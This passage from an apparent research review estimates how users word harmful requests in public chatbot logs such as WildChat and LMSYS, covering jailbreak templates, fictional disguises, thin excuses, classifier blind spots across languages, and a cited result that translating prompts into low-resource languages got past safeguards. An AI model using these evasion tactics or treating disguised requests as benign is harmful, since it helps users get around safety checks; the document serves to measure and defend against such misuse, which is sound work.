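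The edit trees suggest that people who use a jailbreak usually start with one. In trees with a jailbreak, the first one was in the earliest prompt 83.1% of the time. This could be an overestimate, because Deshmukh and colleagues grouped prompts into a tree only if roughly their first 300 words overlapped substantially. If a chatbot refused to write a story and the user then pasted a long jailbreak template in front of the request, the new prompt might not overlap enough with the old one. It would then start a new tree, and the jailbreak would be counted as part of the user's first attempt even though it followed a refusal.

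### When the user drops the story

A user can also reveal a disguise by dropping it in a later message. Suppose the chatbot writes the sitcom scene and the user replies, "Great, now take out the stage directions and sign it from me." That reply shows that the user wanted an email. If the user instead asks for a scene in which Dan gets his revenge, the sitcom request was sincere.

Counting such replies would be a fairly direct test. A researcher could take conversations that begin with flagged fiction and check whether any later message asks for the same content without the characters or setting. Because people often start new chats, the researcher would also have to check the same user's other conversations from that day. This is roughly possible with WildChat, which includes the timestamps and scrambled IP addresses that the LMSYS log lacks.

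A message that drops the story is good evidence of a disguise, but the test wouldn't show that users who never drop it wanted a story. Once the chatbot has written the heroine's email, a user can copy it out of the script and send it to Dan without writing the chatbot another message.

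## How often is a harmful request put plainly, in everyday language?

Probably more than half of the harmful requests in the 2023 and 2024 logs were worded plainly. This is an estimate by subtraction, because no study appears to have labelled a large sample of harmful requests by their wording.

The simplest estimate comes from ToxicChat, where people read the messages. About a quarter of the toxic opening messages were jailbreaking, and Lin and colleagues noticed no deliberate trick in the other three-quarters or so. The share of plain requests is probably lower than that, because the annotators were looking for users trying to fool the chatbot, and they could easily have taken a sitcom scene about Dan for a sincere request. Some of the remaining messages may also be insults rather than requests.

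For WildChat, the answer depends mostly on fiction. About 71% of the toxic conversations in the English part of the log ask for fiction, and the seven most prominent templates account for roughly 5% of the toxic total. If none of the templates were in the fiction conversations, about 24% of toxic conversations would have neither. The plain share then depends on how much of the fiction users really wanted:

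| Fiction that users sincerely wanted | Plain share of toxic conversations |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Half | about 60% |
| All | 95% |

Plain requests are a majority if at least 37% of the fiction was sincere. That seems likely, because most of it is erotica and fan fiction that people kept revising for its own sake. Gupta and colleagues also quote Reddit users who called ChatGPT's fiction "addictive" and were impressed by its knowledge of even obscure fictional worlds.

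The table leaves out rarer templates and excuses that don't involve fiction, such as a claimed profession, so all three shares should be somewhat lower. It also counts conversations, and a few hundred people wrote most of the fiction, so the share could be quite different if each person counted once.

### Why there is no proper count

Some datasets separate plain requests from disguised ones, but only because their makers wrote them that way. *WildGuard* (2024), a paper on a moderation tool, calls these "vanilla" and "adversarial". Its researchers generated the plain prompts, then disguised them with two to seven tactics that Jiang and colleagues' method collected from the logs. They also used real messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, but labelled those for harm, based on OpenAI's classifier. Jiang and colleagues built their own training set in much the same way, using GPT-4 to write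 plain harmful requests in thirteen risk categories. The balance of plain and disguised prompts in these datasets is a design choice, so it isn't evidence of how users phrase their requests.

*KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a set of test prompts in Kazakh, includes both direct requests and prompts where the harm is in the situation the user describes. Requests about drugs and other regulated goods tend to be direct, while prompts about self-harm or family more often describe a situation. The dataset doesn't label this difference yet, but its makers plan to.

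Deshmukh and colleagues' collection of 275,635 story prompts is the closest thing to a labelled sample of real messages. A language model labelled the components of each prompt, including whether it was explicit and whether it contained a jailbreak. On 100 prompts that people also labelled, the model's precision averaged 0.72 across components and its recall 0.87. Combining the two labels would give a rough count of explicit stories requested without a jailbreak. But it wouldn't show which of those requests used the story as a disguise, and it would leave out harmful requests that don't involve stories.

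Definitions of plainly worded harmful requests are easier to find than counts of them. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) describes "simple harmful prompts" as prompts that state their intent openly, and says safety filters can usually catch them easily. That may be true of a request for a bomb recipe, but a user can also state exactly what they want without using words that a toxicity classifier would flag.

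### Everyday requests that the classifiers passed

Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, found some of these while studying what people ask chatbots about digital security and privacy. They used only the English messages in the public version of the enlarged WildChat release, which leaves out flagged conversations. They removed messages longer than 7,000 characters and messages starting with jailbreak openings they had noticed in the data. They then used a vote among language models to pick out 14,727 security and privacy prompts from the remaining 1.7 million messages.

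The researchers read 450 of these prompts and found that 31 (6.9%) asked for help with attacks, exploits or similar misuse. Nine targeted a person, nine targeted a computer system and six targeted a platform's rules. The other seven asked for help preparing for something potentially harmful or avoiding its consequences.

The examples are ordinary. One user wanted to find out when a contact was online without the contact knowing. Another wanted a script that would run programs with administrator rights the user didn't have. A third asked how to open a private browsing window on a computer where their organisation had disabled it. None of these users invented a story, gave the chatbot a role or used an abusive word. The third request is also barely harmful and could come from a bored office worker.

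Other users added a short excuse. One asked for help making a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, "for educational purposes". Another told the chatbot it was a security consultant and asked for a long list of browser exploits "so we can review and fix them". Anyone labelling requests by wording would have to decide whether a three-word excuse turns a plain request into a reframed one. Careful labellers could disagree, and their choice would change the share of requests counted as plain.

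The 6.9% is not the rate of harmful requests among security prompts, because Kim and colleagues read the same number from each of nine topics, although the topics differ greatly in size:

| Topic | Prompts found | Harmful, of 50 read |
|---|---|---|
| Network and system security | 4,847 | 0 |
| Application and data security | 4,552 | 0 |
| System compromise and exploitation | 3,147 | 11 |
| Accounts and authentication | 2,442 | 3 |
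| Data privacy and ethics | 2,239 | 2 |
| Social engineering | 1,960 | 4 |
| Emerging technologies | 1,132 | 3 |
| Platform policy and enforcement | 377 | 3 |
| Online harassment and safety | 336 | 5 |

This sample is stratified, which ensures that small topics are represented but gives them too much weight in the total. A harassment prompt was about fourteen times as likely as a network security prompt to be read.

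Multiplying each topic's harmful share by its number of prompts corrects for this. System compromise, for example, contributes 22% of 3,147, or about 692. The nine results add up to about 1,209, which is 5.8% of 21,032, the total of the "prompts found" column. That total is larger than 14,727 because a prompt can belong to several topics, so the correction is only approximate. More than half of the estimate also depends on the eleven harmful prompts in system compromise.

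Applied to the 14,727 prompts, 5.8% comes to about 850 messages, or one in every 2,000 that Kim and colleagues searched. These prompts can't be used to work out what share of harmful requests are put plainly, because the researchers had removed many of the jailbreaks beforehand and told the language models to reject clear jailbreaking attempts and fiction with no security purpose.

Refusals by newer models give a broader but cruder indication of what the classifiers missed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a test on 100,000 English prompts, on any topic, from the same public version of WildChat. Beam and two other open-weight models refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of them. The report treats this mainly as a check for excessive refusals, but notes that some of the prompts may be harmful. If half of the refusals were justified, about 1% to 2% of the prompts would be harmful requests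 that both classifiers missed, though nobody has labelled the wording of these either.

### How people word ordinary requests

A harmful request made in one plain sentence would be surprising only if people usually worded their requests more elaborately. *Show or Tell?* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) provides a baseline by studying how WildChat users phrase their requests, whatever they ask for.

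They started with 317,373 opening messages. A language model separated requests from simple factual questions, and assigned every word in a request to one of four parts:

- the request, which is the task itself;
- the context, which supports the request and includes any text the user pastes in;
- the role that the user gives the chatbot;
- the expression, which is all the remaining wording, such as "please" or "can you help me".

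In the message "You are a comedian. Please write a nasty message about my colleague Dan, who takes credit for my work," the role is "a comedian", the request is to write the nasty message, and the clause about taking credit is context. "You are" and "please" are part of the expression.

The model first learned this task from a small batch of messages labelled by a person. The model and GPT-4o then each labelled a total of 762 new messages over three rounds. Where the two agreed closely, GPT-4o's labels went into the training data unchecked, and where they disagreed, the person chose or corrected the labels. Agreement between the two models rose from 57% in the first round to 87% in the third.

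After the labelling, the researchers removed messages that made no request, along with consecutive messages that were too similar or came very close together. This left 211,414 messages from 18,964 users between April 2023 and May 2024.

Bare commands were common in WildChat. Zhu and colleagues compared WildChat messages with requests that Wikipedia editors and members of a question-and-answer forum had made to each other. WildChat users spent much less of their text on expressing the request, and their expressions were less varied. "Write a nasty message about my colleague Dan" is therefore a normal way to talk to a chatbot, and a user who types it may not have thought about refusals.

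People also add context as they gain experience. Zhu and colleagues followed 2,092 users who had started at least ten conversations over more than two weeks. Their first requests mostly consisted of one or two bare commands. By the twentieth request, bare commands were still common, but many more requests included context.

This makes disguised requests harder to recognise, because an experienced user who surrounds a harmful request with background details may do the same with every request. Asking the model to play a role is also ordinary, and "act as" followed by a role and a task is a frequent pattern in the data. Jiang and colleagues found that giving the model a personality was among the most common jailbreak tactics, but without a comparable count for harmless requests, it's unclear how much of that is specific to jailbreaks.

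Applying the same four-part labelling to harmless requests could settle this. If 20% of flagged requests and 18% of harmless ones gave the chatbot a role, the role would be weak evidence of a trick. If only 3% of harmless requests did, the evidence would be much stronger. A fair comparison would also match requests by task, because people who want stories probably assign roles more often than people who want summaries, whether or not the story is harmful.

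### Are harmful requests more complicated than ordinary ones?

Creo and colleagues compared the two statistically. Their 2,224,629 conversations come from six sources:

| Source | Conversations |
|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 |
| WildChat | 990,372 |
| ShareGPT, a site where people shared their chats | 90,665 |
| DEF CON 32 event | 72,050 |
| OASST2, a collection by the OpenAssistant project | 65,143 |
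| DEF CON 31 event | 6,399 |

They sorted the conversations by toxicity alone, as in their jailbreak count, into successful jailbreaks, unsuccessful jailbreaks and "normal" conversations. They then sampled up to 10,000 of each type from each source, for a total of 103,981. LMSYS and WildChat could supply at most 30,000 each, so at least 42% of the sample comes from the four smaller sources, which make up about 11% of the collection.

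The researchers used twelve measures of complexity. The simplest is length in words. The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, so "no, no, no, stop" scores 0.5. Compression measures how much a program can shorten a text by replacing repeated passages with codes. To measure predictability, the researchers had a small language model assign a probability to each token in a message, then averaged the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A token with a probability of one half scores 0.7, while one with a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9. Other measures covered readability, how well successive messages fit together, and how many things a reader has to keep in mind.

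With this much data, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Creo and colleagues therefore used Cliff's delta, which measures how far one group tends to score above another. It compares every member of the first group with every member of the second:

delta = (pairs where the first is higher − pairs where the second is higher) / all pairs

Suppose three harmful messages have 12, 30 and 50 words, and three ordinary ones have 10, 20 and 40. The harmful message is longer in six of the nine possible pairs and shorter in three, so delta is (6 − 3) / 9, or 0.33. A delta of 0 means neither group tends to be higher, and a delta of 1 means every member of the first group is above every member of the second. Creo and colleagues treated a delta between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible.

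Comparing three groups in pairs on twelve measures gives 36 deltas, with a mean of 0.016. The mean exaggerates the similarity because positive and negative differences cancel out. The standard deviation, 0.085, is a better guide, and it is still well within the negligible range.

Only three deltas fell outside that range, all between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. They were 0.20 for length, −0.18 for the type-token ratio and −0.16 for compression. A delta of 0.20 means that, ignoring ties, the user's message from the jailbreak was longer than the one from the normal conversation in 60% of pairs. The difference in length may largely explain the other two, since longer texts repeat more words and both measures tended to fall as length rose.

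These results are consistent with most harmful requests being plain, but they don't show that most are, because a reframed request could also resemble an ordinary one. Many harmless requests contain stories and roles too.

The study can't show that templates are simple either. A template with no toxic words would count as normal, even if the chatbot's reply was toxic. This could affect many templates, because OpenAI's classifier caught few of ToxicChat's jailbreaking messages.

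### Is there a ceiling on complexity?

Creo and colleagues also argue that human jailbreaks have a ceiling of complexity, perhaps because of the limits of language or human thinking. They cite the small differences they measured, the lack of change over time, and the shape of the distributions, but none of this establishes a ceiling.

Cliff's delta compares whole groups of messages, so a negligible delta doesn't show that there is a ceiling on how complex jailbreaks get. Suppose 10% of toxic messages were templates, each more complex than every ordinary message, and the other 90% were just like ordinary messages. Delta would be 0.10, because the templates would rank higher in every comparison and the rest would break even. That is negligible by the study's own standard, however complex the templates were. Templates made up an estimated 4% to 10% of flagged messages in the big logs, so the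 study could easily have missed them.

The evidence on change over time comes only from WildChat, which covers about a year, and it describes the same mixture of mostly sexual requests. Creo and colleagues found that none of the distributions followed a power law, in which extreme values are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. But other distributions, such as the lognormal, have no upper limit either. Some of the measures, such as the type-token ratio, could never follow a power law because they can't exceed 1.

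One of the study's results fits poorly with the idea of a fixed human limit. The largest differences between sources were between the two DEF CON events, with a delta of −0.45 for length. People at the same conference, a year apart, wrote messages of quite different lengths, perhaps because the events set them different tasks. Creo and colleagues see this as a sign that specialist communities and the general public write alike. But they checked samples from the two events and ShareGPT by hand and found that most of the conversations weren't jailbreak attempts.

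A simpler explanation for why users didn't write more complicated requests is that plain ones often worked. The most used model in the LMSYS log had no safety-related training, and GPT-3.5 answered about four in ten of the disallowed questions that Shen and colleagues asked it without a template. Logs from 2023 and 2024 are poor evidence of how complicated requests would become if plain ones stopped working.

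Creo and colleagues acknowledge that their data covers only what people tried during that period. They worry that researchers could publish more sophisticated jailbreaks that ordinary users could then copy. Even without new jailbreaks, copying is a problem for the idea of a ceiling, because a user can find and paste a template without doing the difficult writing.

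## How often do harmful requests come in languages other than English?

Published figures show that nearly half of the messages in WildChat are in a language other than English. About half of its toxic conversations probably are too, but that estimate comes from subtraction, because nobody seems to have published a count of flags by language for either log.

Zhao and colleagues ran a language detector over the turns of both logs:

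| Language | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| English | 52.9% | 78.0% |
| Chinese | 13.4% | 2.5% |
| Russian | 11.6% | 2.8% |
| French | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Spanish | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| German | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Other | 14.7% | 11.3% |

The number of smaller languages found depends on the language-detection software and the counting rules. Zheng and colleagues report 154 languages in the LMSYS log, with Portuguese the most common after English, while Zhao and colleagues, who ignored languages with 100 or fewer user messages, found 65. The English share is more stable. The log's language tags mark 777,453 of its one million conversations (77.7%) as English.

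### Toxic conversations by subtraction

Zhao and colleagues break down WildChat's toxic turns by category and by month, but not by language. Counting them by language should be easy, since each WildChat record includes a detected language and the moderation results, as Ma and colleagues describe. The count would require a version of the log that keeps the flagged conversations.

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to a multilingual study of harm in these logs. Its training set, which covers 17 languages, includes about 430,000 real samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat that GPT-4o labeled for harm. Sex crimes and sexual content were the two largest categories, so the sexual slant of the flagged traffic isn't limited to English. The paper's main text doesn't report what share of the samples in each language was harmful.

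Two counts from earlier sections allow a rough answer for WildChat. The public version of the 2023–24 log leaves out 201,796 conversations as toxic, and Gupta and colleagues' figures for fiction and non-fiction add up to 94,870 toxic conversations in English. The rest must be in other languages:

| | Conversations | Toxic | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 573,453 | 94,870 | 16.5% |
| Other languages | 466,332 | 106,926 | 22.9% |
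| All | 1,039,785 | 201,796 | 19.4% |

By this calculation, 53% of the toxic conversations are not in English. That figure is accurate only if Gupta and colleagues counted nearly every English conversation, because any they left out would be in the second row. They probably did, since their total is 55% of the log and English accounts for 53% of its turns.

The published counts for LMSYS show only that at most 43% of flagged conversations are in languages other than English. Zeng and colleagues found a moderation flag on 4.03% of the opening messages in English, or about 31,300 conversations. That is at least 57% of the 54,427 flagged conversations in the whole log.

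Comparing user turns doesn't narrow down the rate outside English. Zeng and colleagues found flags on 3.65% of English user turns, and Zhao and colleagues found them on 3.08% of user turns in all languages. But the 3.08% comes from a random sample of 1,000 examples. If those are conversations, they contain about 2,000 user turns, and the true figure could be anywhere from 2.3% to 3.8% because of sampling error alone. The rate outside English could then be anywhere from zero to about 4.5%.

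The WildChat result also changes the estimate for templates. The seven templates that Zhao and colleagues counted made up 3.6% of the user turns that either classifier flagged, across all languages. Narotica, the one they print, is in English, and the others probably are too. English accounts for 47% of the flagged turns, so if people pasted the templates only into English conversations, the templates would make up about 7.6% of English flagged turns. That is closer to the 7% to 10% estimated for override phrases in the English part of the LMSYS log. Some Russian or Chinese speakers presumably pasted an English template and added a question in their own language, which would lower that share.

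### Why a flag rate can mislead

The higher toxic share outside English doesn't show that people writing in other languages asked for more harmful things. The share also counts flagged chatbot replies, a few very active users could account for much of it, and the classifiers may make more mistakes in some languages than in others.

A classifier's flag rate depends on three things: the share of messages that are harmful, the share of those that it catches (its recall), and the share of harmless messages that it flags by mistake:

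flag rate = harmful share × recall + harmless share × false-alarm rate

Suppose users send 10,000 messages in each of three languages, and 500 of them (5%) are harmful in every case. The classifier has these error rates:

| | Recall | False-alarm rate | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 60% | 1% | 300 | 95 | 3.95% |
| Language B | 30% | 1% | 150 | 95 | 2.45% |
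| Language C | 30% | 5% | 150 | 475 | 6.25% |

Speakers of B appear to send far fewer harmful messages than speakers of A, but only because the classifier misses more of them. Speakers of C appear to send the most, although the classifier misses the same share of their harmful messages as it does for B. We can't infer from the flag rates that the true share is 5% in every language. Correcting the rates would require hand-labelled messages, like those in ToxicChat, for each language.

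Real classifiers do vary this much. Kumar and colleagues tested OpenAI's newer "omni" classifier on four sets of prompts, in English and in other languages. The scores are F1:

| Test set | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX | 87.5 | 74.1 |
| OpenAI's moderation test set | 74.4 | 68.1 |
| MultiJail | 82.6 | 66.9 |
| XSafety | 58.0 | 22.5 |

The score fell on every set, though by very different amounts. Kumar and colleagues also measured recall on several collections of toxic text. The classifier caught 34% of the toxic messages in a set of Thai tweets, 42% in a Ukrainian set, 54% in an English one and 99.8% in a Portuguese one. The sets differ in more than language, so the Portuguese messages may just be cruder. Still, classifiers don't necessarily do best in English.

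These results are for a classifier that OpenAI had already improved outside English, while the logs from 2023 and early 2024 contain output from older classifiers. WildChat adds more uncertainty because its Detoxify threshold is low, at 0.1. Zhao and colleagues don't say which languages they looked at when they chose this threshold or when they checked flagged messages by hand. If Detoxify often scores harmless Chinese or Russian text just above 0.1, WildChat's non-English conversations are like those in language C.

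Some newer classifiers seem to perform much more evenly across languages. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares F1 scores for detecting harmful replies, not harmful requests. WildGuard scores 74.5 in English but 44.4 in Arabic, while a mid-sized Qwen3Guard model scores 79.3 in English and 78.6 in Arabic.

However, the benchmark behind those scores consists of translated English examples. People writing in Arabic may express the same harm quite differently, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives reason to doubt that scores would be as even on messages originally written in each language. The study tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages on pairs of messages that look alike but do different things, such as a slur used as an attack and the same slur used in solidarity. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system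 was worse than a native speaker at separating harmful messages from harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between languages grew.

Sabadin and colleagues also found one system that made both kinds of error, false alarms and missed harmful requests, most often in the same language. Such a system could flag a normal-looking share of requests in that language while missing most of the harmful ones, because the false alarms would offset the misses in the total.

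Human labels wouldn't remove all the uncertainty. Kumar and colleagues had three people judge samples in each of 16 languages as harmful or safe. Their agreement averaged only 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa on which 1 means perfect agreement.

### Most of the research is in English only

ToxicChat, the main set of hand-labelled messages, is more than 99% English. Lin and colleagues removed the non-English messages because there were too few, and warn that the dataset might not represent conversations in other languages. Zeng and colleagues had to drop more than 222,000 LMSYS conversations because the study's word patterns are in English. The studies of security prompts by Kim and colleagues, of fiction by Gupta and colleagues and by Deshmukh and colleagues, and of refusals by Kireyev also cover only English. Zheng and colleagues likewise used only English conversations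 to identify the topics people discuss in the LMSYS log.

There are practical reasons for this, since researchers have to read examples to check their labels, and a team that reads English and Chinese can't check Turkish. As a result, nearly all the evidence on how people word harmful requests comes from people writing in English. We can't assume that the estimates of how many requests are plain, reframed or pasted hold for the non-English half of WildChat's toxic conversations. Russian-speaking users, for instance, may have had their own forums and templates, or used fewer templates and made more plain requests.

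JailbreakHub probably wouldn't reveal such templates, because people write mostly in English on the sites it draws on.

Jiang and colleagues' catalogue of tactics probably leans towards English too, whatever languages they started with. They kept a message only if Llama Guard classified the answer to it as harmful. Kumar and colleagues say the first version of Llama Guard covers only English, and they found that the third performed too poorly on multilingual text to label their real samples. The classifier could easily have missed a harmful answer in Korean, and the user's request would then have been excluded.

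### Own language, mixed languages, or a translated request

Non-English requests appear in logs for at least three reasons. The user may be writing in their own language, mixing languages as bilingual people do, or translating a request to get around the chatbot's refusal in English.

Most of the non-English requests in WildChat are probably of the first kind, going by where the users were:

| Location of IP address | Share of addresses | Language | Share of turns |
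|---|---|---|---|
| China and Hong Kong | 14.6% | Chinese | 13.4% |
| Russia | 15.6% | Russian | 11.6% |
| France | 3.4% | French | 3.4% |
| Germany | 3.6% | German | 1.3% |
| United States, United Kingdom and Canada | 27.3% | English | 52.9% |

The two columns count different things, and some people hide their location. But the surplus is in English, not in Chinese, Russian, French or German, so many users must have been writing in English from countries where it isn't the main language.

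Other services show the same pattern. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) covers 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024, sampled across 227 countries. English was strongly overrepresented in Asia and Africa, particularly where the models of the time handled local languages badly. Users there presumably wrote in English to get better answers. The share of harmful requests written in English therefore overstates the share from native English speakers.

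Zhao and colleagues also noticed that WildChat users commonly switch between languages. One user asked in Chinese how to write a paper's "introduction", leaving that word in English. Another asked in Chinese for a short English dialogue between a student and a psychologist. A language detector that gives each message a single label will label both Chinese, even though the second user wanted English text. If that user had asked for an insulting English message about Dan instead, the case would count as Chinese by the language of the request but English by the language of the insult.

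Safety researchers have given the most attention to translation as a tactic. Sabadin and colleagues summarise a 2023 experiment in which Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data. The share that got past one widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. The share was much lower for languages with more training data. The result shows a weakness in a model of that time, but not how many users knew about it or tried to exploit it.

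It also makes the tactic an unlikely explanation for most of WildChat's non-English traffic. Chinese and Russian make up more than half of that traffic and have plenty of training data, so translating a request into them would have helped a user little. People using the tactic may not have known which languages worked, but if it had been common, there would probably be many more requests in rarely used languages.

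Users could have benefited from the same weakness without trying to evade anything. According to Sabadin and colleagues' summary, Deng and colleagues found in 2024 that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training data as in well-resourced ones, even when users had no adversarial intent. A harmful reply in such a language therefore does not indicate that the user chose the language to get around safeguards.

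### Which clues could tell them apart

WildChat includes several clues to a user's usual language that the LMSYS log lacks:

| Clue | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Languages the browser is set to accept | yes | no |
| Country and state | yes | no |
| Other messages in the conversation | yes | yes |
| The same user's other conversations | roughly, from scrambled IP addresses and browser details | no |

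Suppose someone asks in Spanish for an insulting message about Dan. If their browser is set to accept Spanish, their IP address is in Mexico and the rest of the conversation is in Spanish, they were almost certainly writing in their own language. If the conversation switches between Spanish and English both before and after the request, the user is probably bilingual. A language switch is suspicious when a user asks in English, gets a refusal, and then sends the same request in a language that appears in none of their other chats.

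No single clue is enough. Country is weak evidence in places with many migrants and students. Ma and colleagues found substantial use of languages other than English in WildChat's 37,845 Australian conversations, where translation was the most common task. Browser settings can also be misleading, because people borrow computers or never change the default.

If few people translate harmful requests to avoid a refusal, most mismatches between a request's language and the languages listed by the browser can have other causes. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 harmful requests in languages other than English were translated to avoid a refusal, and that 90 of those 100 show a mismatch. Suppose that 10% of the other 9,900 requests, or 990, also show one. A researcher who treated every mismatch as evasion would count 1,080 requests, but only 90 of them, or about 8%, would be evasion.

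The language a user wants the answer in might help a little in identifying translated requests. Someone who translated a request into a language they can't read may ask for the answer in English. *OLA* (2026), a study of whether chatbots reply in the language bilingual users expect, found 335 conversations in the enlarged WildChat log that mixed Korean and English. Only 45 of them (13%) specified the language of the answer, and many of those were translation requests. Explicit instructions to answer in English are therefore fairly unusual among people who mix the two languages, but they have innocent uses, as the student's dialogue shows.

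The refusal is the most useful clue because it gives the user a reason to switch languages. A researcher could search the full version of WildChat for refused English requests, then check whether the same user sent a matching request in another language within the next few hours. This search would require comparing the meaning of messages across languages, and it would miss anyone who translated the request before trying it in English.

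## Do these logs represent the people who use chatbots today?

The logs probably don't represent today's chatbot users very well. Visitors could use the chatbots behind the two logs for free and without an account, but were told that researchers might publish their chats. These conditions must have attracted some people and put off others. Many LMSYS visitors came to test models, and WildChat's users wrote far more fiction and code than the users of at least one mainstream chatbot. OpenAI has found that it can still use WildChat's old prompts to predict roughly how often its newer models misbehave. But that finding is about the models' answers and doesn't show that people still word harmful requests as they did in 2023.

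### What people came to do

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) studies how users react to chatbots' answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. It treats LMSYS-Chat-1M mainly as a record of people evaluating models, and WildChat as closer to users' real needs. The LMSYS conversations are shorter and contain more edge cases and poorly defined tasks.

Testing probably affects both the number of harmful requests and their wording. People testing a chatbot don't need a cover story and may type the bluntest request they can think of, or paste in a famous jailbreak to see whether it still works.

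The service also affects how people write. *Search Arena* (2025), which collected conversations with chatbots that search the web, compared its prompts with those in 100,000 conversations from the public version of the enlarged WildChat. The average WildChat prompt was about ten times as long. *Search Arena* attributes the difference to users' goals, since people ask search chatbots more questions about current events. Some of the gap may come from the automated prompts in WildChat's later months, but people looking up a fact have little reason to write long prompts on any service.

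### Different models attracted different requests

Visitors to the LMSYS site sent very different messages to different models. Zeng and colleagues compared the 24 models with at least 2,000 English conversations each, using the harassment and hate labels that come with the log. They separated opening messages, which people wrote before the model had replied, from messages that followed a reply:

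| Messages counted | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Highest divided by lowest | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening messages | 0.20% | 7.03% | 35.8 | 1.14 |
| Opening messages, without duplicates | – | – | 15.4 | 0.88 |
| Messages after a reply | 0.34% | 2.26% | 6.7 | 0.44 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so it uses all 24 models. It's a better measure here than the 35.8 figure, which depends on just six flagged opening messages to one model, Llama-2-7b-chat. By either measure, the models differed most on opening messages, which users wrote before the model replied.

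A model's reply can't have provoked a user's opening message, so Zeng and colleagues conclude that most of the difference comes from which users each model attracts. Since the labels mostly pick up requests for toxic text, the result applies to harmful requests too. Models with little safety training tended to get more of these requests, but there were exceptions. Vicuna-7B was among the models with the least harassment, while ChatGLM-6B, which its developers had tuned for chat, was among those with the most.

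A model may "attract" harmful requests because different people choose it, or because the same people save their worst requests for models they expect to comply. We can't separate these explanations using the log. The log also mixes chats in which visitors picked a model with anonymous battles in which they couldn't. Including the battles should make the models look more alike, so the differences were probably even larger in the chats where visitors picked the model.

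The share of harmful requests in the LMSYS log depends partly on which models the site offered. If the default model had not been Vicuna-13B, the same visitors could have made harmful requests at a different rate, or the site could have attracted different visitors.

Kireyev found a similar problem when measuring how refusals affect users. For GPT-4o, a refusal had one of the study's larger effects in a sample of general WildChat traffic, but lowered the chance of another message by only 2.9 percentage points in a sample with extra risky prompts. Only GPT-3.5 had a positive estimate. Its refused users seemed 8.2 points more likely to write again, though the uncertainty range included no effect, and Kireyev attributes the result to persistent users retrying the same request. How people respond to a refusal on one service is therefore a poor guide to how they respond on another, even with the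 same model.

### WildChat's users and Bing Copilot's

WildChat's makers guess that its users were more technically literate than most, because Hugging Face is a site for people who work with AI models. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat's users with those of a mainstream product, Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Their Copilot data came from April to September 2024 and included the full histories of 11,905 users. They chose these users at random within levels of activity, so that people who used Copilot on many days were well represented. They then used GPT-4o-mini to sort conversations from both services by topic and by the user's goal.

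The table compares occasional users, who were active on no more than ten days:

| Topic | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming and scripting | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Travel and tourism | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

Even WildChat's occasional users did much more writing and programming. WildChat's mix of topics was closest to that of Copilot's heaviest users, who were active on at least 26 days. On a measure where 0 means an identical mix, WildChat was 0.19 away from those users and 0.28 away from Copilot's occasional ones. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat doesn't represent typical conversations with AI.

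Bing Copilot is an imperfect standard of comparison, however. It is part of a search engine, and at the start of the study about 62% of tasks were simple factual lookups. The sample covers only the English-language interface and leaves out anyone who used Copilot between January and March 2024, because the study was designed to follow new users from their first conversation. That rule must have removed many regular users. A random sample of ChatGPT users might fall between the two services.

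The surplus of creative writing matters because about 71% of the toxic English conversations in WildChat involve fiction. A rough calculation shows how much this depends on who was using the service. In Gupta and colleagues' figures, 34.7% of fiction conversations are toxic, compared with 7.2% of the rest. Fiction makes up 34% of the conversations, but only 7.1% if each user counts once. Suppose a service had that smaller share of fiction and the same toxic rates within each group:

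- Toxic fiction would make up 0.071 × 34.7% ≈ 2.5% of all conversations.
- Other toxic conversations would make up 0.929 × 7.2% ≈ 6.7%.

About 9% of conversations would then be toxic, instead of 17%, and only 27% of the toxic ones would involve fiction. The real rates within each group would probably differ too, since the most prolific story writers may not write like everyone else. But a change in the mix of users is enough by itself to reduce fiction from a majority of toxic conversations to a minority.

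Hicke and Tomlinson's results also suggest how such a mix changes over time. Individual Copilot users' messages became only 6% to 10% more complex, while the average across all users rose about three times as much. The difference came from newcomers, who had other habits from the start. If harmful requests follow the same pattern, their wording has probably changed since 2024 more because new people have arrived than because earlier users have changed how they write.

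### OpenAI's test of old prompts on new models

OpenAI was in an unusual position to check whether WildChat is useful for studying current chatbots despite these differences, because it could compare the log with its own private traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes the test.

They took a random sample of about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 and removed the chatbot's last answer from each. Five newer OpenAI models each wrote a replacement: o3 and the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Another copy of GPT-5 Thinking then checked the new answers for 19 kinds of bad output. Eleven concern content, such as hate, sexual material, or help with violent or non-violent wrongdoing. The other eight concern misbehavior, such as inventing facts, hiding uncertainty, or lying about the use of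 tools.

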